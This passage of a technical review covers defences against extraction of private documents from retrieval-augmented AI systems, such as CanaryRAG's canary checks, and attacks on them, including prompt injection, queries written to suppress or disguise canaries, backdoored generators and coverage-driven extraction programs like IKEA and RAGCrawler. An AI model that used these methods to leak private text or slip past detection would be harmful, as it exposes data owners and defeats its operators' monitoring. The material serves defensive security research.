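Suppose the watermark favours a secret half of the vocabulary and the words are independent. In 100 words of unmarked text, about 50 would come from that half, with a standard deviation of 5. A count of 65 would be three standard deviations above the expected value. A single short answer rarely contains enough words for this test, so the owner combines several answers. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, 12 queries were enough for a true positive rate of 100% at a false positive rate of 1%.

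The watermark can survive some rewording that would remove a random string. It doesn't prevent theft, and it helps only if the thief uses the documents in a service that the owner can question. A thief who took only part of the collection might have missed the invented articles. If the collection contained five and the thief took a random half of the documents, the chance of taking at least one is 97%. The real chance may be lower, because Liu and colleagues make the articles unlike the other documents so that the prepared questions reliably find them, which could also make them harder for an extraction attack to reach.

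### The Dragos experiment: canaries in prompts

An operator who rents the generator from another company sends that company private chunks with every query. The request may also pass through a router, a service that forwards it to one of many companies that run models. In the second half of 2026, the security firm Dragos used canaries to find out who reads such requests on the way.

Moore (2026) reports in *Three breaches, endless leaks* that the firm put canaries into two million prompts. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), each prompt contained a unique web address and fake keys to an empty account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. The researchers sent each secret in only one request to one provider (UA.News, *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*), so any attempt to use a key or open an address identified the prompt that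 somebody had read.

The canaries revealed breaches at at least three providers. In the largest case, attackers stole a couple of hundred keys, tried some of them within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests to AWS, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The earliest breach happened in mid-July, but none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them, the German site KIberblick reported in *Dragos* (2026).

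Some leaks involved no break-in, because some resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Dragos found them by sending identical requests for the same model through different resellers and noting which routes led to use of the secrets. UA.News reports that systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the hidden addresses from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October. The share was about two-thirds among requests marked for no data collection or no retention. After the findings, the routing service OpenRouter removed three providers and began adapting the method for continuous testing.

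CanaryRAG would have missed all of these leaks because the data escaped from the prompt, not through the answer. Its random strings would have gone out with the stolen prompts without alerting anyone, whereas a fake key raises an alarm when someone tries it. An operator could put both into a prompt. FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, part of a guide to AI governance, describes using traceable markers in data sent to hosted models to detect disclosure.

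Such an alarm goes off only after someone has read the data, whereas a check on the output stream can block the text before the reader sees it. The alarm also requires the reader to try a key or open an address. Anyone who read the prompts and did neither left no trace, so there were at least three breaches.

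## The second path: testing whether the canary can still be made to appear

An answer without canaries may come from an ordinary question, or from an attack that told the generator to omit or disguise the codes. The oracle path is meant to tell these cases apart. While the generator answers the user, a second generation receives the same query along with an instruction to copy out the marked text. An ordinary question, such as one about prednisone, doesn't prevent the model from copying a record, so the canaries should appear. An instruction to hide the codes should affect this generation too, so missing canaries indicate an attack.

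In their stack analogy, Xie and colleagues compare a canary that appears in the answer to an out-of-bounds read, and a canary missing from the oracle path to a stack canary corrupted by an out-of-bounds write. The second comparison is closer to the original StackGuard, which checks whether the canary's value has changed.

### The wrapped query

The oracle query has the form

q_orc = Ψ(q, ℓ)

where q is the user's query, ℓ is an instruction designed to make a model reveal its context, and Ψ is a fixed way of joining them, such as putting one after the other. The software sends q_orc to the oracle model along with retrieved text that contains canaries. The output serves only as a test, and the user never sees it.

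In Xie and colleagues' diagram, the oracle prompt contains the marked text, the copying task and the user's query, in that order. The target prompt contains a description of the assistant, the marked text, a rule for using that text, and then the query. The diagram abbreviates the rule, but it requires the generator to add a tag when a user makes certain requests, presumably for the text itself. The target path may therefore not depend entirely on the generator copying canaries without being told to.

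The query comes last in both prompts, so any instruction in it competes with the operator's earlier instructions. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied this competition in attacks that steal system prompts by measuring attention, the weight a model gives to each earlier token as it writes. Early in the answer, attention shifted from the operator's instruction against leaking to the attacker's query. Attention weights depend exponentially on underlying scores, so, all else being equal, an average lead of one point gives the attacker's words about 2.7 times the weight of the operator's.

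The oracle path can detect an instruction to hide canaries only if that instruction overrides the copying task. The same effect could help it do so, but this is only an inference, because Yang and colleagues studied instructions that forbid copying, and the oracle task requires it.

### How many canaries are enough

Let m be the number of different canaries, and R(y) the set of those that appear in the oracle output y. The oracle path registers an integrity violation if

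|R(y)| < t

Xie and colleagues usually set the threshold t to m − 1, so one canary may be missing. A model can drop or misspell a random string by chance, so requiring every canary would cause too many false alarms. If a model reproduces each of three canaries with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, it misses at least one in 3% of harmless queries, but two or more in only 0.03%. Real failures are probably less independent, because a model that answers the question and ignores the copying task omits all three canaries at once.

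With a single canary, t would be zero, and the oracle path could never raise an alarm. The operator therefore needs at least two different canaries, and the text the oracle model copies must contain enough of them to reach the threshold. The prednisone chunk has only one sentence, so the software would have to put several canaries in front of it.

An attacker gains little from the tolerance for one missing canary. A query that hides one of the three canaries gets past the oracle path, but the target path blocks the answer if either of the other two appears.

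CanaryRAG treats a violation in either path as an attack, so it catches everything that either check catches but also raises the false alarms of both. If each check alone wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless queries, the two together would flag between 0.1% and 0.2%.

*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) uses the same either-or rule to find models with a hidden backdoor. Its "canaries" are simple factual questions, such as "What is the capital of France?" The software adds two to each prompt and compares the replies with stored ones. A second test checks the output for drift in meaning.

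### The four possible outcomes

| Target path | Oracle path | Decision | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No canary | Enough canaries | Pass | An ordinary query, or an attack that neither check registers |
| No canary | Too few canaries | Block | The query hides or disguises canaries, or a harmless query has disrupted the copying task |
| Canary | Enough canaries | Block | A plain demand for a copy |
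| Canary | Too few canaries | Block | An attempt to hide the canaries that worked only in the oracle path |

Suppose the retriever of the health-advice service fetches a record of three sentences, and the software puts a different canary before each, so that t = 2. A patient asks how long people take prednisone for a rash. In the target path, the generator answers that one patient took it for two weeks, and no canary appears. In the oracle path, the model copies the record with all three canaries and may then answer the question. The answer passes because three canaries are enough.

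An attacker then asks for the record word for word but without any codes. The generator complies, and the target path contains the whole record and no canary. In the oracle path, the model has instructions both to copy everything and to leave out the codes. If it leaves out the canaries, the software blocks the answer, but if it copies them, the attack goes undetected. In tests by Xie and colleagues, the model left out enough canaries that adding the oracle path raised detection of two adaptive attacks from 52% or less to at least 94%.

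The software can confirm that a query has passed the oracle test as soon as the second canary appears, but it can't confirm a failure until the oracle output ends. The published rule for releasing text to the user depends only on the target path. If the record has 60 tokens, each buffer holds six, and both paths run at the same speed, the software could have sent the attacker 54 tokens of the record by the time the oracle output ends without a canary.

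An operator can prevent this by withholding the answer until enough canaries have appeared in the oracle path. If a record has three sentences of equal length with a canary before each, that happens about a third of the way through, so an honest user wouldn't have to wait for the whole record to be copied.

### One chunk, one run and a small model

The oracle output doesn't have to be useful to anyone, so Xie and colleagues keep it short by giving the oracle model only one chunk, chosen at random from those the retriever fetched. With five chunks of equal length, this cuts the text to copy by four-fifths. They reason that an instruction that suppresses canaries in the full set is likely to suppress them in a single chunk too.

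That is plausible for a general instruction to leave out codes. But if an instruction affected only one of the five chunks, the oracle model would receive that chunk 20% of the time. Over ten such queries, though, the chance of at least one alarm would still be 89%, assuming the draws are independent and the oracle path always catches the instruction when it draws that chunk.

The oracle model runs once per query, whereas a summariser that processes each chunk separately runs k times. With only one run, the result depends partly on chance. The operator could repeat the test when a query fails, which would remove some false alarms but also give attackers a second chance to pass.

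The third saving comes from using a separate oracle model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 7 billion parameters. The oracle needs roughly the same amount of computation however large the generator is, and total computation in the tests was 1.9 times that of an undefended system. The three generators tested were also small. Two had 8 billion parameters and one had 3 billion, less than half the size of the oracle. The experiments don't show how well the oracle would work with a much larger generator.

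### Known-answer detection

Researchers had already used planted tasks to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an application processes. For example, a job applicant could add a line to a CV that instructs the screening model to approve it. In known-answer detection, the software prompts a model to repeat a random string and ignore the suspect text that follows. If the string is missing from the output, the text probably contained an instruction that the model followed instead.

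*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) gives a formal description of the method. In slightly simplified notation, the software flags the material x if

k ∉ g(s(k) ‖ x)

where k is the secret string, s(k) the instruction to repeat it, g the detection model, and ‖ means that one text follows the other.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) compared known-answer detection with nine other defences. With GPT-4 as the detection model, known-answer detection missed 0% to 12% of instances of the strongest attack, depending on the application's task. It raised false alarms on only one of seven tasks, where it flagged 7% of the clean texts. An attack can still escape detection if it diverts the application but leaves the planted task intact.

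Known-answer detection checks third-party material, such as a CV or a web page, which shouldn't contain any instructions to the model. The oracle path applies the same test to the user's own message, which nearly always contains a request. CanaryRAG also puts its strings inside the private text, rather than in the instruction as known-answer detection does, so the model has to copy the text to reproduce them. The oracle path therefore tests whether the query interferes with copying in particular.

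A later method, *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), fine-tunes the detection model to be easier to divert. The model then drops the planted task more readily when the material contains an instruction, which makes it better at detection but less safe for answering users. In the main tests, DataSentinel missed at most 7% of existing attacks and wrongly flagged at most 1% of clean texts.

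### In what sense it is a game

DataSentinel is a game in the mathematical sense, with two sides that pursue opposite goals. For a single example, the formula is

min over g of { max over x of [ −loss(k, g(x)) − α loss(y, f(x)) ] + β loss(k, g(x₀)) }

Here x is the attacker's text, x₀ is clean text, f is the application's model, and y is the output the attacker wants from it. The loss is small when a model's output is close to the desired one, and α and β are adjustable weights. The attacker looks for a text that makes the detection model g repeat the string k and the application produce y. The defender adjusts g so that it repeats k when given clean text but not when given the attacker's text. Liu and colleagues alternate between these steps for three rounds.

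CanaryRAG has no such procedure. Xie and colleagues use "integrity equilibrium" to mean the expected result for a harmless query, in which no canary appears in the target path and enough appear in the oracle path. They don't define payoffs or derive an equilibrium. The operator chooses the canaries, the copying task and the threshold in advance, and the method doesn't adjust them in response to attacks.

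The word "game" better describes the attacker's problem. The same message enters both prompts, and it has to keep the canaries out of the target path's output while letting them into the oracle path's. Telling the model to avoid codes risks an alarm in the oracle path, and telling it to print them risks one in the target path. The attacker faces this conflict even when they know the exact strings. For DataSentinel, by contrast, Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the string.

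A query that affected the two generations differently would get past both checks. Xie and colleagues try to write such queries by asking for a short, harmless answer before demanding the private text, so that the oracle model can finish its copying task first. They don't prove that these queries must fail, so the evidence for the method comes from the attacks they tested.

### When the oracle is a different model

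The operator wants to know how a query affects the generator, but an oracle path that runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only tests the query's effect on that model. The attack succeeds if the generator follows an instruction to hide canaries and the oracle model copies them anyway. This could happen when the generator is large and the instruction is too complicated for a smaller oracle model to follow. Liu and colleagues compared ten models in 2023 and found that prompt injection tended to work better on larger ones, with a correlation of 0.63 between model size and attack success.

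A less capable oracle model helps the attacker only when it ignores the query's instructions and carries on copying. If the query demands an encoded copy and the oracle model produces gibberish, the canaries are missing and the alarm goes off.

Running the oracle path on the generator itself would remove one source of disagreement, but the two prompts would still differ. Liu and colleagues found that this difference matters in known-answer detection. They tested two models that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection, using each as both the detection model and the application's model. The detectors missed 99% and 95% of the attacks, mostly because the models ignored the injected instructions, as they had been trained to do. But 5% and 4% of the missed attacks still made the application carry out the attacker's task, even though the same model had resisted the instruction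 in the detection prompt.

These results suggest that an oracle model should be at least as easy to influence as the generator. It may not need to be large. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters for DataSentinel, and it missed 1% of attacks on average and raised almost no false alarms. CanaryRAG uses its oracle model without fine-tuning, which makes CanaryRAG easier to install, but the operator has to check how closely the oracle model's reactions match the generator's.

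### Harmless queries that disrupt the copying task

A harmless query can fail the oracle test if the model applies the user's instructions for the answer to the copying task. A doctor might ask for a yes or no, or a programmer for only data in a strict format. If the oracle model replies with a single word or a short data record, it omits the canaries and the software blocks a legitimate answer. A request to answer in Spanish is probably less risky, because a model that translates a record will often leave a random string unchanged.

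Xie and colleagues list formatting demands, encoding, translation and paraphrase among the techniques attackers use to disguise output. Few patients need an encoded answer, but many people have good reasons to ask for a translation or a table. The tests for false alarms use harmless questions from three datasets, covering medical advice, Wikipedia and biomedicine, but include no separate set of harmless queries with strict demands on the form of the answer. The low false positive rates may therefore not hold for a service whose users often make such demands.

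Experience with DataSentinel suggests this is worth testing. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran DataSentinel on messages to assistants in eight fields, such as coding, shopping and teaching. DataSentinel wrongly flagged between 18% and 66% of the harmless messages, depending on the field. On harmless output from external tools, which is closer to the material it was built for, the rate was 6% or less in six of the eight fields but 48% in one.

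Only about 3 in 13 of the harmless messages contained extra instructions that agreed with the operator's rules. The false positive rate was 66%, so the detector must also have flagged many messages without such instructions. A likely reason is that even an ordinary user message is a request that competes with the planted task.

The percentages don't apply directly to CanaryRAG. DataSentinel's planted task includes an instruction to ignore everything else, and its training makes the model easy to divert. CanaryRAG's oracle model can both copy the record and answer the question, and the low false positive rates on plain questions suggest that the question seldom prevents the copying.

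Jia and colleagues deal with the problem by dropping the planted task. Their detector examines the model's attention between the input and the operator's instructions, then classifies the input as contradicting those instructions, agreeing with them or doing neither. In the same tests, it wrongly flagged at most 1% of harmless inputs in any field. An operator who runs the oracle model on their own machines could try a similar classifier on queries that fail the copying test, before blocking the answer.

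## Detection rates and leakage under attack

Xie and colleagues tested CanaryRAG by running two extraction attacks against three RAG systems and counting the chunks the attacker recovered. On one system, they also measured how many attack queries raised an alarm, including queries written to avoid detection.

### Chunks recovered with each defence

The medical system retrieves from ChatDoctor, a set of conversations between patients and doctors, and generates answers with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The Wikipedia system uses an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a mode that writes out its reasoning before the answer. The biomedical system retrieves from BioASQ and uses a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Xie and colleagues sampled 500 chunks for each system, chosen to cover a wide range of subjects.

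The attacks were Pirates and RAG-Thief. Each could make up to 1,500 attempts, or three per chunk, and started with ten prompts on the collection's subject. Without these initial prompts, attackers recovered nothing from any system that used CanaryRAG.

The table shows chunk recovery rates. The last column includes the margins that Xie and colleagues give for CanaryRAG, in percentage points.

| System and attack | No defence | Re-ranking | Summaries | RAGFort | CanaryRAG |
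|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Pirates | 97.4% | 95.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% | 1.6% (±1.2) |
| Medical, RAG-Thief | 73.4% | 72.4% | 65.4% | 37.8% | 2.4% (±1.4) |
| Wikipedia, Pirates | 78.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% | 42.4% | 5.4% (±3.6) |
| Wikipedia, RAG-Thief | 49.6% | 48.0% | 10.4% | 37.0% | 8.8% (±3.6) |
| Biomedical, Pirates | 71.0% | 70.6% | 43.0% | 53.8% | 0.4% (±0.2) |
| Biomedical, RAG-Thief | 63.4% | 62.6% | 29.4% | 38.0% | 0.2% (±0.2) |

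CanaryRAG had the lowest recovery rate in every row. On the medical system, Pirates extracted 487 of the 500 chunks with no defence and 8 with CanaryRAG running.

Xie and colleagues also give one overall figure per defence, the average recovery rate as a fraction of the undefended average. Adding up the columns and dividing reproduces their numbers. For CanaryRAG, the calculation is

(1.6 + 2.4 + 5.4 + 8.8 + 0.4 + 0.2) / (97.4 + 73.4 + 78.4 + 49.6 + 71.0 + 63.4) = 18.8 / 433.2 = 0.04

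The same division gives 0.98 for re-ranking, 0.67 for summaries and 0.60 for RAGFort. It gives more weight to rows where the undefended attack did well. Averaging the six ratios weights each row equally and gives 0.98 for re-ranking, 0.63 for summaries, 0.61 for RAGFort and 0.05 for CanaryRAG. CanaryRAG's lead hardly changes, but the gap between summaries and RAGFort shrinks from about 0.07 to 0.02. Summaries beat RAGFort in three of the six rows, including both attacks on the biomedical system.

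Of the 94 chunks that got past CanaryRAG, 71 came from the Wikipedia system. RAG-Thief's 8.8% there is not clearly better than the 10.4% under summarisation, because the difference is smaller than the margin of error on either figure. Only the Wikipedia system uses a reasoning model, which might treat the random strings as noise and leave them out. But that system also has its own collection and embedding model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

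The undefended figures depend heavily on the set-up. Coşğun and colleagues attacked a BioASQ system that used the same generator and embedding model, but RAG-Thief stopped early after recovering only 16.5% of the chunks. Its best result in a separate set of runs was 27.9%. Xie and colleagues' version started with ten prompts, which may have kept it running longer. A recovery rate of 0.2% is very low compared with any of these baselines, so uncertainty about them mainly affects the ranking of the weaker defences.

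None of the three rival defences blocks answers, so the table doesn't show whether CanaryRAG is better than other detectors. CanaryRAG's average is 3.1%. The two filters combined in *LeakDojo* did about as well against plain requests for copies, though on different systems and with a different measure. The filters did much worse against the request to sort the documents. A sorted list of complete chunks would still contain the canaries, so CanaryRAG should catch that request, although Xie and colleagues don't report testing it.

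### What the worst case includes

CanaryRAG stopped each flagged answer in this experiment, but the attacker could still make all 1,500 attempts. Xie and colleagues therefore call the results a worst case. They expect recovery to be almost zero if the operator blocks users after the first few alarms.

A rough calculation supports this. In the separate detection test, CanaryRAG caught 99.2% of ordinary attack queries on the medical system. At that rate, about 12 of 1,500 attempts would escape detection. Pirates recovered 8 chunks from that system and RAG-Thief recovered 12, or roughly one per missed attempt. If the operator suspended each account at its first alarm, and every query had an independent 0.8% chance of escaping detection, the attacker would need an average of about 124 accounts to get a single query through.

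These attacks build new queries from the text they steal, so stopping answers also deprives them of material for further queries. This probably explains why recovery fell to zero when the attacker had no starting prompts. An attacker with a long list of prepared queries wouldn't depend on earlier answers, but few of those queries would go undetected. If each undetected query leaked one new chunk, extracting half of a 500-chunk collection would take about 31,000 queries.

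The small collections make the percentages look worse than they would in a large system. Twelve undetected queries that each yield one chunk would expose 2.4% of a collection of 500, but only about 0.02% of a collection of 50,000. For a large knowledge base, the number of leaked answers is more informative than the recovery rate.

"Worst case" here means only that no one was suspended. Xie and colleagues describe the attackers as aware of the canaries, but the only extra knowledge they specify the attackers having is the subject of the collection. The Pirates and RAG-Thief attacks predate CanaryRAG and include nothing designed to evade it. Their recovery rates are therefore a poor guide to how much an adaptive attacker could extract.

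### Attackers who try to hide the canary

Xie and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on the medical system only. Some queries were written to suppress the canaries, and others to disguise them. Both kinds also included an attempt to bypass the oracle path. The researchers ran CanaryRAG once with both paths and once with the target path alone. The table shows the share of attack queries it detected.

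| Attack | Target path alone | Both paths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demand for copies | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Attempt to suppress the canary | 51.8% | 94.1% |
| Attempt to disguise the canary | 23.4% | 95.6% |

Against ordinary attacks, the oracle path added one percentage point to the detection rate. An operator who expects only ordinary attacks could omit it and save most of the extra computation. Against adaptive attacks, the target path alone missed about half of suppression attempts and three-quarters of disguise attempts. Adding the oracle path reduced these miss rates to 5.9% and 4.4%.

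If both versions of CanaryRAG faced the same queries, then among the attacks that escaped the target path, the oracle path caught 88% of suppression attempts, 94% of disguised attempts, and only 56% of ordinary attacks. This fits the design, because a plain demand for a copy matches the oracle model's own task.

Xie and colleagues don't report how many attack queries they used. With 200 queries, a measured rate of 94.1% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus three percentage points, and with 1,000 it would be about one and a half. The small difference between the rates for suppression and disguise could be due to chance, but the improvement from adding the oracle path is far too large to be explained that way.

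Recovery rates for adaptive attacks are also missing. At a detection rate of about 94% (a 5.9% miss rate), about 89 of 1,500 adaptive attempts would escape detection, compared with 12 for ordinary attacks. If each undetected attempt yielded one new chunk, an attacker who kept trying without being suspended would recover about 18% of the medical collection. The real figure could be lower, because an undetected query may also have extracted nothing, or higher, because one answer can contain several chunks.

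Suspending accounts would help a great deal if the misses were random, but the published averages don't show whether they are. If each query had an independent 5.9% chance of escaping detection, an attacker who lost every account at its first alarm would get an average of one query through for every 16 accounts. But the same 5.9% average could come from a few wordings that escape almost every time and many that never do. An attacker who found a reliable wording could then use it for chunk after chunk without losing an account.

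Earlier defences give some reason to worry that attacks adapted to CanaryRAG would evade it more often. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers for most of them reported rates near zero. CanaryRAG was not among the 12, and its second path makes it harder to evade than a single filter. But its designers wrote the evasions they tested it against, choosing variants they consider representative of the main ways around the canaries, and they don't report an automated search for others.

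The small generators are another limitation. A larger model might copy a random string more faithfully when the attacker asks for everything, but it might also be more reliable at omitting the string when the attacker tells it to.

### SNAPRAG and the canary check

SNAPRAG appeared in November 2026, four months after CanaryRAG. Coşğun and colleagues didn't test it against canary tokens, and nobody else seems to have published such a test.

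SNAPRAG's main advance is in retrieval, whereas CanaryRAG checks only the generator's output. SNAPRAG still instructs the generator to copy text exactly, so the canaries should appear in the answer much as they do in other ordinary attacks.

The published attack program sends a single seed query and creates all later queries from the chunks that come back, so it also depends on the first query succeeding. If CanaryRAG stopped the first answer before any text got out, the program would have no chunks to work from and would end. The attacker could restart it with another seed, but that could trigger another alarm.

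All this is inferred from how the two programs work, and an experiment could still show otherwise. It also applies only to SNAPRAG as published. If an attacker combined SNAPRAG's method of choosing queries with an attempt to hide the canaries, the detection rates for adaptive attacks would be a better guide to how often the attack is caught. Each query that escaped detection would then probably give the attacker more new text, because SNAPRAG wastes fewer queries on chunks it already has.

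### An outside test with intact and compromised generators

*RAGLeak*, published in October 2026, appears to contain the only test of CanaryRAG by other researchers. They set up the defence themselves and used three generators of about 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. The systems answered questions about medical conversations and Enron emails, or wrote Python code. Their knowledge bases were far larger than 500 chunks. The medical one came from a dataset of about 100,000 conversations.

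An attack succeeds in this test if the extracted text has a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 with the retrieved documents. The results are the share of queries that succeeded, so they are not comparable to the recovery rates for whole collections.

Plain prompt injection tells the generator to repeat its context. The other attacks use backdoors, hidden behaviours trained into the generator before the operator installs it. Two earlier kinds of backdoor make the generator copy or paraphrase the retrieved documents. The table shows the average success rate over the nine combinations of generator and collection, calculated from the published results, with the range in brackets.

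| Attack | No defence | CanaryRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt injection | 39% (3–67%) | 2% (0–9%) |
| Backdoor that copies | 85% (63–100%) | 3% (0–12%) |
| Backdoor that paraphrases | 44% (10–77%) | 13% (0–23%) |

The prompt injection results support Xie and colleagues' main claim, since the defence also worked when other researchers tested it on different collections and generators. It worked almost as well against backdoors that make the generator copy retrieved chunks. A copied chunk usually includes its canary, whether a user's prompt or hidden training caused the copying.

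Paraphrases went undetected more often. Those counted as successes here still shared enough wording with the documents to score above 0.5, so a generator can evidently drop the canary and keep much of the text around it. This is some evidence against Xie and colleagues' argument that paraphrases lose too much of the original for an attacker to rebuild a collection faithfully.

The paper's main finding is that CanaryRAG barely reduced leakage from a generator that had been deliberately compromised before deployment. Xie and colleagues did not set out to solve this problem, since their threat model assumes an intact generator and an attacker who can only send queries. An operator who downloads a model or an add-on from an unknown developer can't assume the generator is intact, and a low alarm rate from CanaryRAG is no evidence that the model is safe.

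*RAGLeak* also compares CanaryRAG with other defences. SelfDefend, which uses a second model to screen queries for malicious content, reduced the success rate of prompt injection to between 0% and 11%. It did little against backdoors that copy, which still succeeded in 63% to 97% of cases.

An overlap filter blocked every answer with a ROUGE-L score above 0.5, the same threshold that defined a successful attack. The zero success rates for all three attacks in the table therefore follow from that definition and don't show that the filter works better than CanaryRAG. The same threshold would cause serious trouble for a coding assistant, because 40% to 44% of answers to harmless programming requests exceeded it. Programs that do similar jobs often share much of their wording, which is also why the success rates for code probably overstate how much an attack leaked.

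The researchers tested one countermeasure for compromised generators. A second model reads the query and the answer, infers what the user wanted, and blocks the answer if it doesn't fit. The check caught every compromised answer when the second model was GPT-5.5, and 94% to 100% when it was a separate copy of the compromised generator. It added about one second per request. The paper doesn't report the check's false positive rate, which is the share of legitimate answers it blocks.

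## Extraction through ordinary questions, which leaves no canary

An attacker can avoid CanaryRAG's checks by asking ordinary questions instead of requesting a copy of the documents. On the imaginary health-advice service, the attacker asks how long people take prednisone for a rash, what side effects they report and which other drugs their doctors try. Any patient might ask these questions, and each answer is a proper use of the documents. The harm is cumulative, because a thousand such answers may contain much of what makes the collection valuable.

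Neither of CanaryRAG's paths should react to this kind of implicit extraction. The generator answers in its own words, so no canary appears in the target path, and nothing in the question stops the oracle model from copying its chunk. If the questions resemble ordinary ones, CanaryRAG should flag them about as often as it flags harmless queries, which was roughly once in a thousand in tests by Xie and colleagues.

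Asking ordinary questions gives the attacker less information to work with. A program that steals whole chunks can build its next query from them, but one that asks ordinary questions sees only short answers that blend several chunks. It has to work out from those answers what it has yet to extract from the collection.

### IKEA: moving from one concept to the next

IKEA, the attack in *Silent Leaks*, starts from the collection's general topic. The attacker uses a language model to list related terms, called anchor concepts. Each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 to the topic, and no two may have a similarity above 0.5, which keeps the list on topic and limits repetition. The model then turns an anchor into a natural question. The anchor "genetic disorders", for example, might become a question about how such disorders manifest and how doctors diagnose them.

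Some anchors are useless because the collection contains nothing about them. IKEA therefore draws each anchor w with a probability proportional to

exp(sum of the penalties for w)

An anchor receives a penalty of −10 if it closely resembles an earlier question that the system refused to answer, and −7 if it resembles one whose answer had little to do with the question. A single refusal of a similar question makes an anchor about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen.

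When a question q brings a useful answer y, IKEA explores the surrounding subject before it returns to the list. It looks for a new anchor w that satisfies

s(w, y) ≥ γ s(q, y), with s(w, q) as low as possible

where s is cosine similarity and γ is 0.5 by default. The new anchor has to stay near the answer but move away from the question. Suppose the question about prednisone and its answer have a similarity of 0.8, so the limit is 0.4. "Adrenal insufficiency", with similarities of 0.45 to the answer and 0.25 to the question, would beat "steroid tapering", with 0.6 and 0.5. "Asthma inhaler", at 0.3 to the answer, would be too far away.

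IKEA adapts the limit to the collection. It takes a small step when an answer is close to its question, which suggests that many documents lie nearby, and a larger step when the answer is more distant, which suggests the edge of a cluster. It stops exploring when the system refuses or when a question or answer becomes too similar to an earlier one.

The anchors seem to matter more than these refinements. On a medical collection, questions brainstormed by a language model had an extraction efficiency of 45%. Randomly chosen anchors raised it to 73%, and the full method reached 92%.

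IKEA's efficiency score is a share of all retrievals, not of the collection, so the statement in *Silent Leaks* that IKEA extracts over 91% of text chunks is easy to misread. With 256 queries and four documents per query, 91% is about 930 documents, less than 1% of a dataset with 112,000 rows.

IKEA was less efficient in the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, where forcing each question to differ from all earlier ones raised a similar score from 24.5% to 35.5%.

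### Coverage as a mathematical problem

Yao and colleagues think that attacks like IKEA stall because each question reacts mainly to recent answers. They define a goal for the whole attack instead. Let O(q) be the set of documents that the retriever fetches for a question q. The coverage of a set of questions S is the size of the union of these sets:

f(S) = |∪ O(q)|, over all q in S

A document counts once toward coverage, however often the retriever fetches it. The attacker may send B questions and wants the highest expected coverage. Coverage is treated as an expected value because the system may be partly random, for instance when it rewrites a question before the search.

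The expected marginal gain of a new question is the number of new documents it should add, given the results so far:

Δ(q | history) = E[f(S ∪ {q}) − f(S)]

A greedy attacker always asks the question with the highest gain, but this can fetch fewer records than a different choice of questions. Suppose a question about rashes fetches records 1 to 4, one about asthma fetches records 5 to 8, and one about prednisone fetches records 1, 2, 5 and 6. All three have a gain of four at the start. An attacker who can ask only two questions and happens to begin with prednisone ends up with six records, while the other two questions would have fetched all eight.

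Yao and colleagues prove that the loss has a limit. An extra question never reduces coverage, and its gain can only shrink as the attacker's holdings grow. If Y is what a question fetches and the attacker's documents grow from R to a larger set R′, then

|Y \ R| ≥ |Y \ R′|

The limit follows from this shrinking gain. Suppose the best series of B questions would still add G documents to what the attacker has. At least one of those questions must add G/B or more, and the greedy choice is at least as good. Each question therefore closes at least 1/B of the remaining gap between the greedy attacker's coverage and the best attacker's. After B questions, at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the gap is left, which approaches 1/e, about 37%, as B grows. The greedy attacker gets at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the coverage the best attacker could expect with the same number of questions.

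The guaranteed coverage is a fraction of what the best possible attacker could cover within the budget. If that attacker could cover only half of a large collection, the guaranteed coverage is about 32% of the collection. The guarantee applies only to retrieval, not to what the answers reveal.

More importantly, no real attacker can follow the greedy rule, because finding the best question requires knowing what every possible question would fetch, and the attacker would need the whole collection to know that. The proof also assumes that the system handles each question independently of earlier ones, which isn't true of a service that restricts users according to their history.

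### How RAGCrawler looks for the next gap

RAGCrawler estimates the gain from the answers, using the growth of a knowledge graph as a proxy for the number of new documents. A language model breaks each answer into facts of the form (prednisone, treats, rash) and adds them to the graph, where nodes are things and links are the relations between them. The model then reads each answer again to find facts it missed. RAGCrawler also merges nodes and links whose embeddings are very similar, so that new wording for an old fact doesn't count as growth.

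To choose what to ask about, the program scores each node partly by how much the graph grew when it asked about that node before:

average past growth + c √(log N / (n + 1))

N is the number of choices so far, n is how often the program has chosen this node, and c is 0.5. The last term favours nodes the program has rarely chosen. After 100 choices, it adds about 1.07 for a node never chosen and 0.34 for one chosen nine times.

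The rest of the score comes from the shape of the graph. Nodes with few links score higher, and so do nodes that lack a relation common among similar nodes. Yao and colleagues illustrate this with a paid assistant for technical support. Suppose the graph contains three problems, one each with storage, replication and authentication, and earlier answers have revealed one hotfix for replication and one for authentication. Storage has none, so its deficit for the relation "hotfix" is the average number of hotfixes per problem, or 2/3. If this deficit is among the largest tenth in the graph, the program's next question is how to fix the storage problem. Otherwise, it is a broader question about storage. The program discards questions too similar to earlier ones and lowers the score of nodes that lead to refusals.

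This is a sensible imitation of the greedy rule, but the 63% guarantee doesn't apply to it. The graph measures facts in answers instead of documents retrieved, and an answer may contain ten new facts from a single document or draw on ten documents without adding a new fact. The program also picks its next node at random from the highest-scoring ones, because the estimates are unreliable.

### What RAGCrawler achieved

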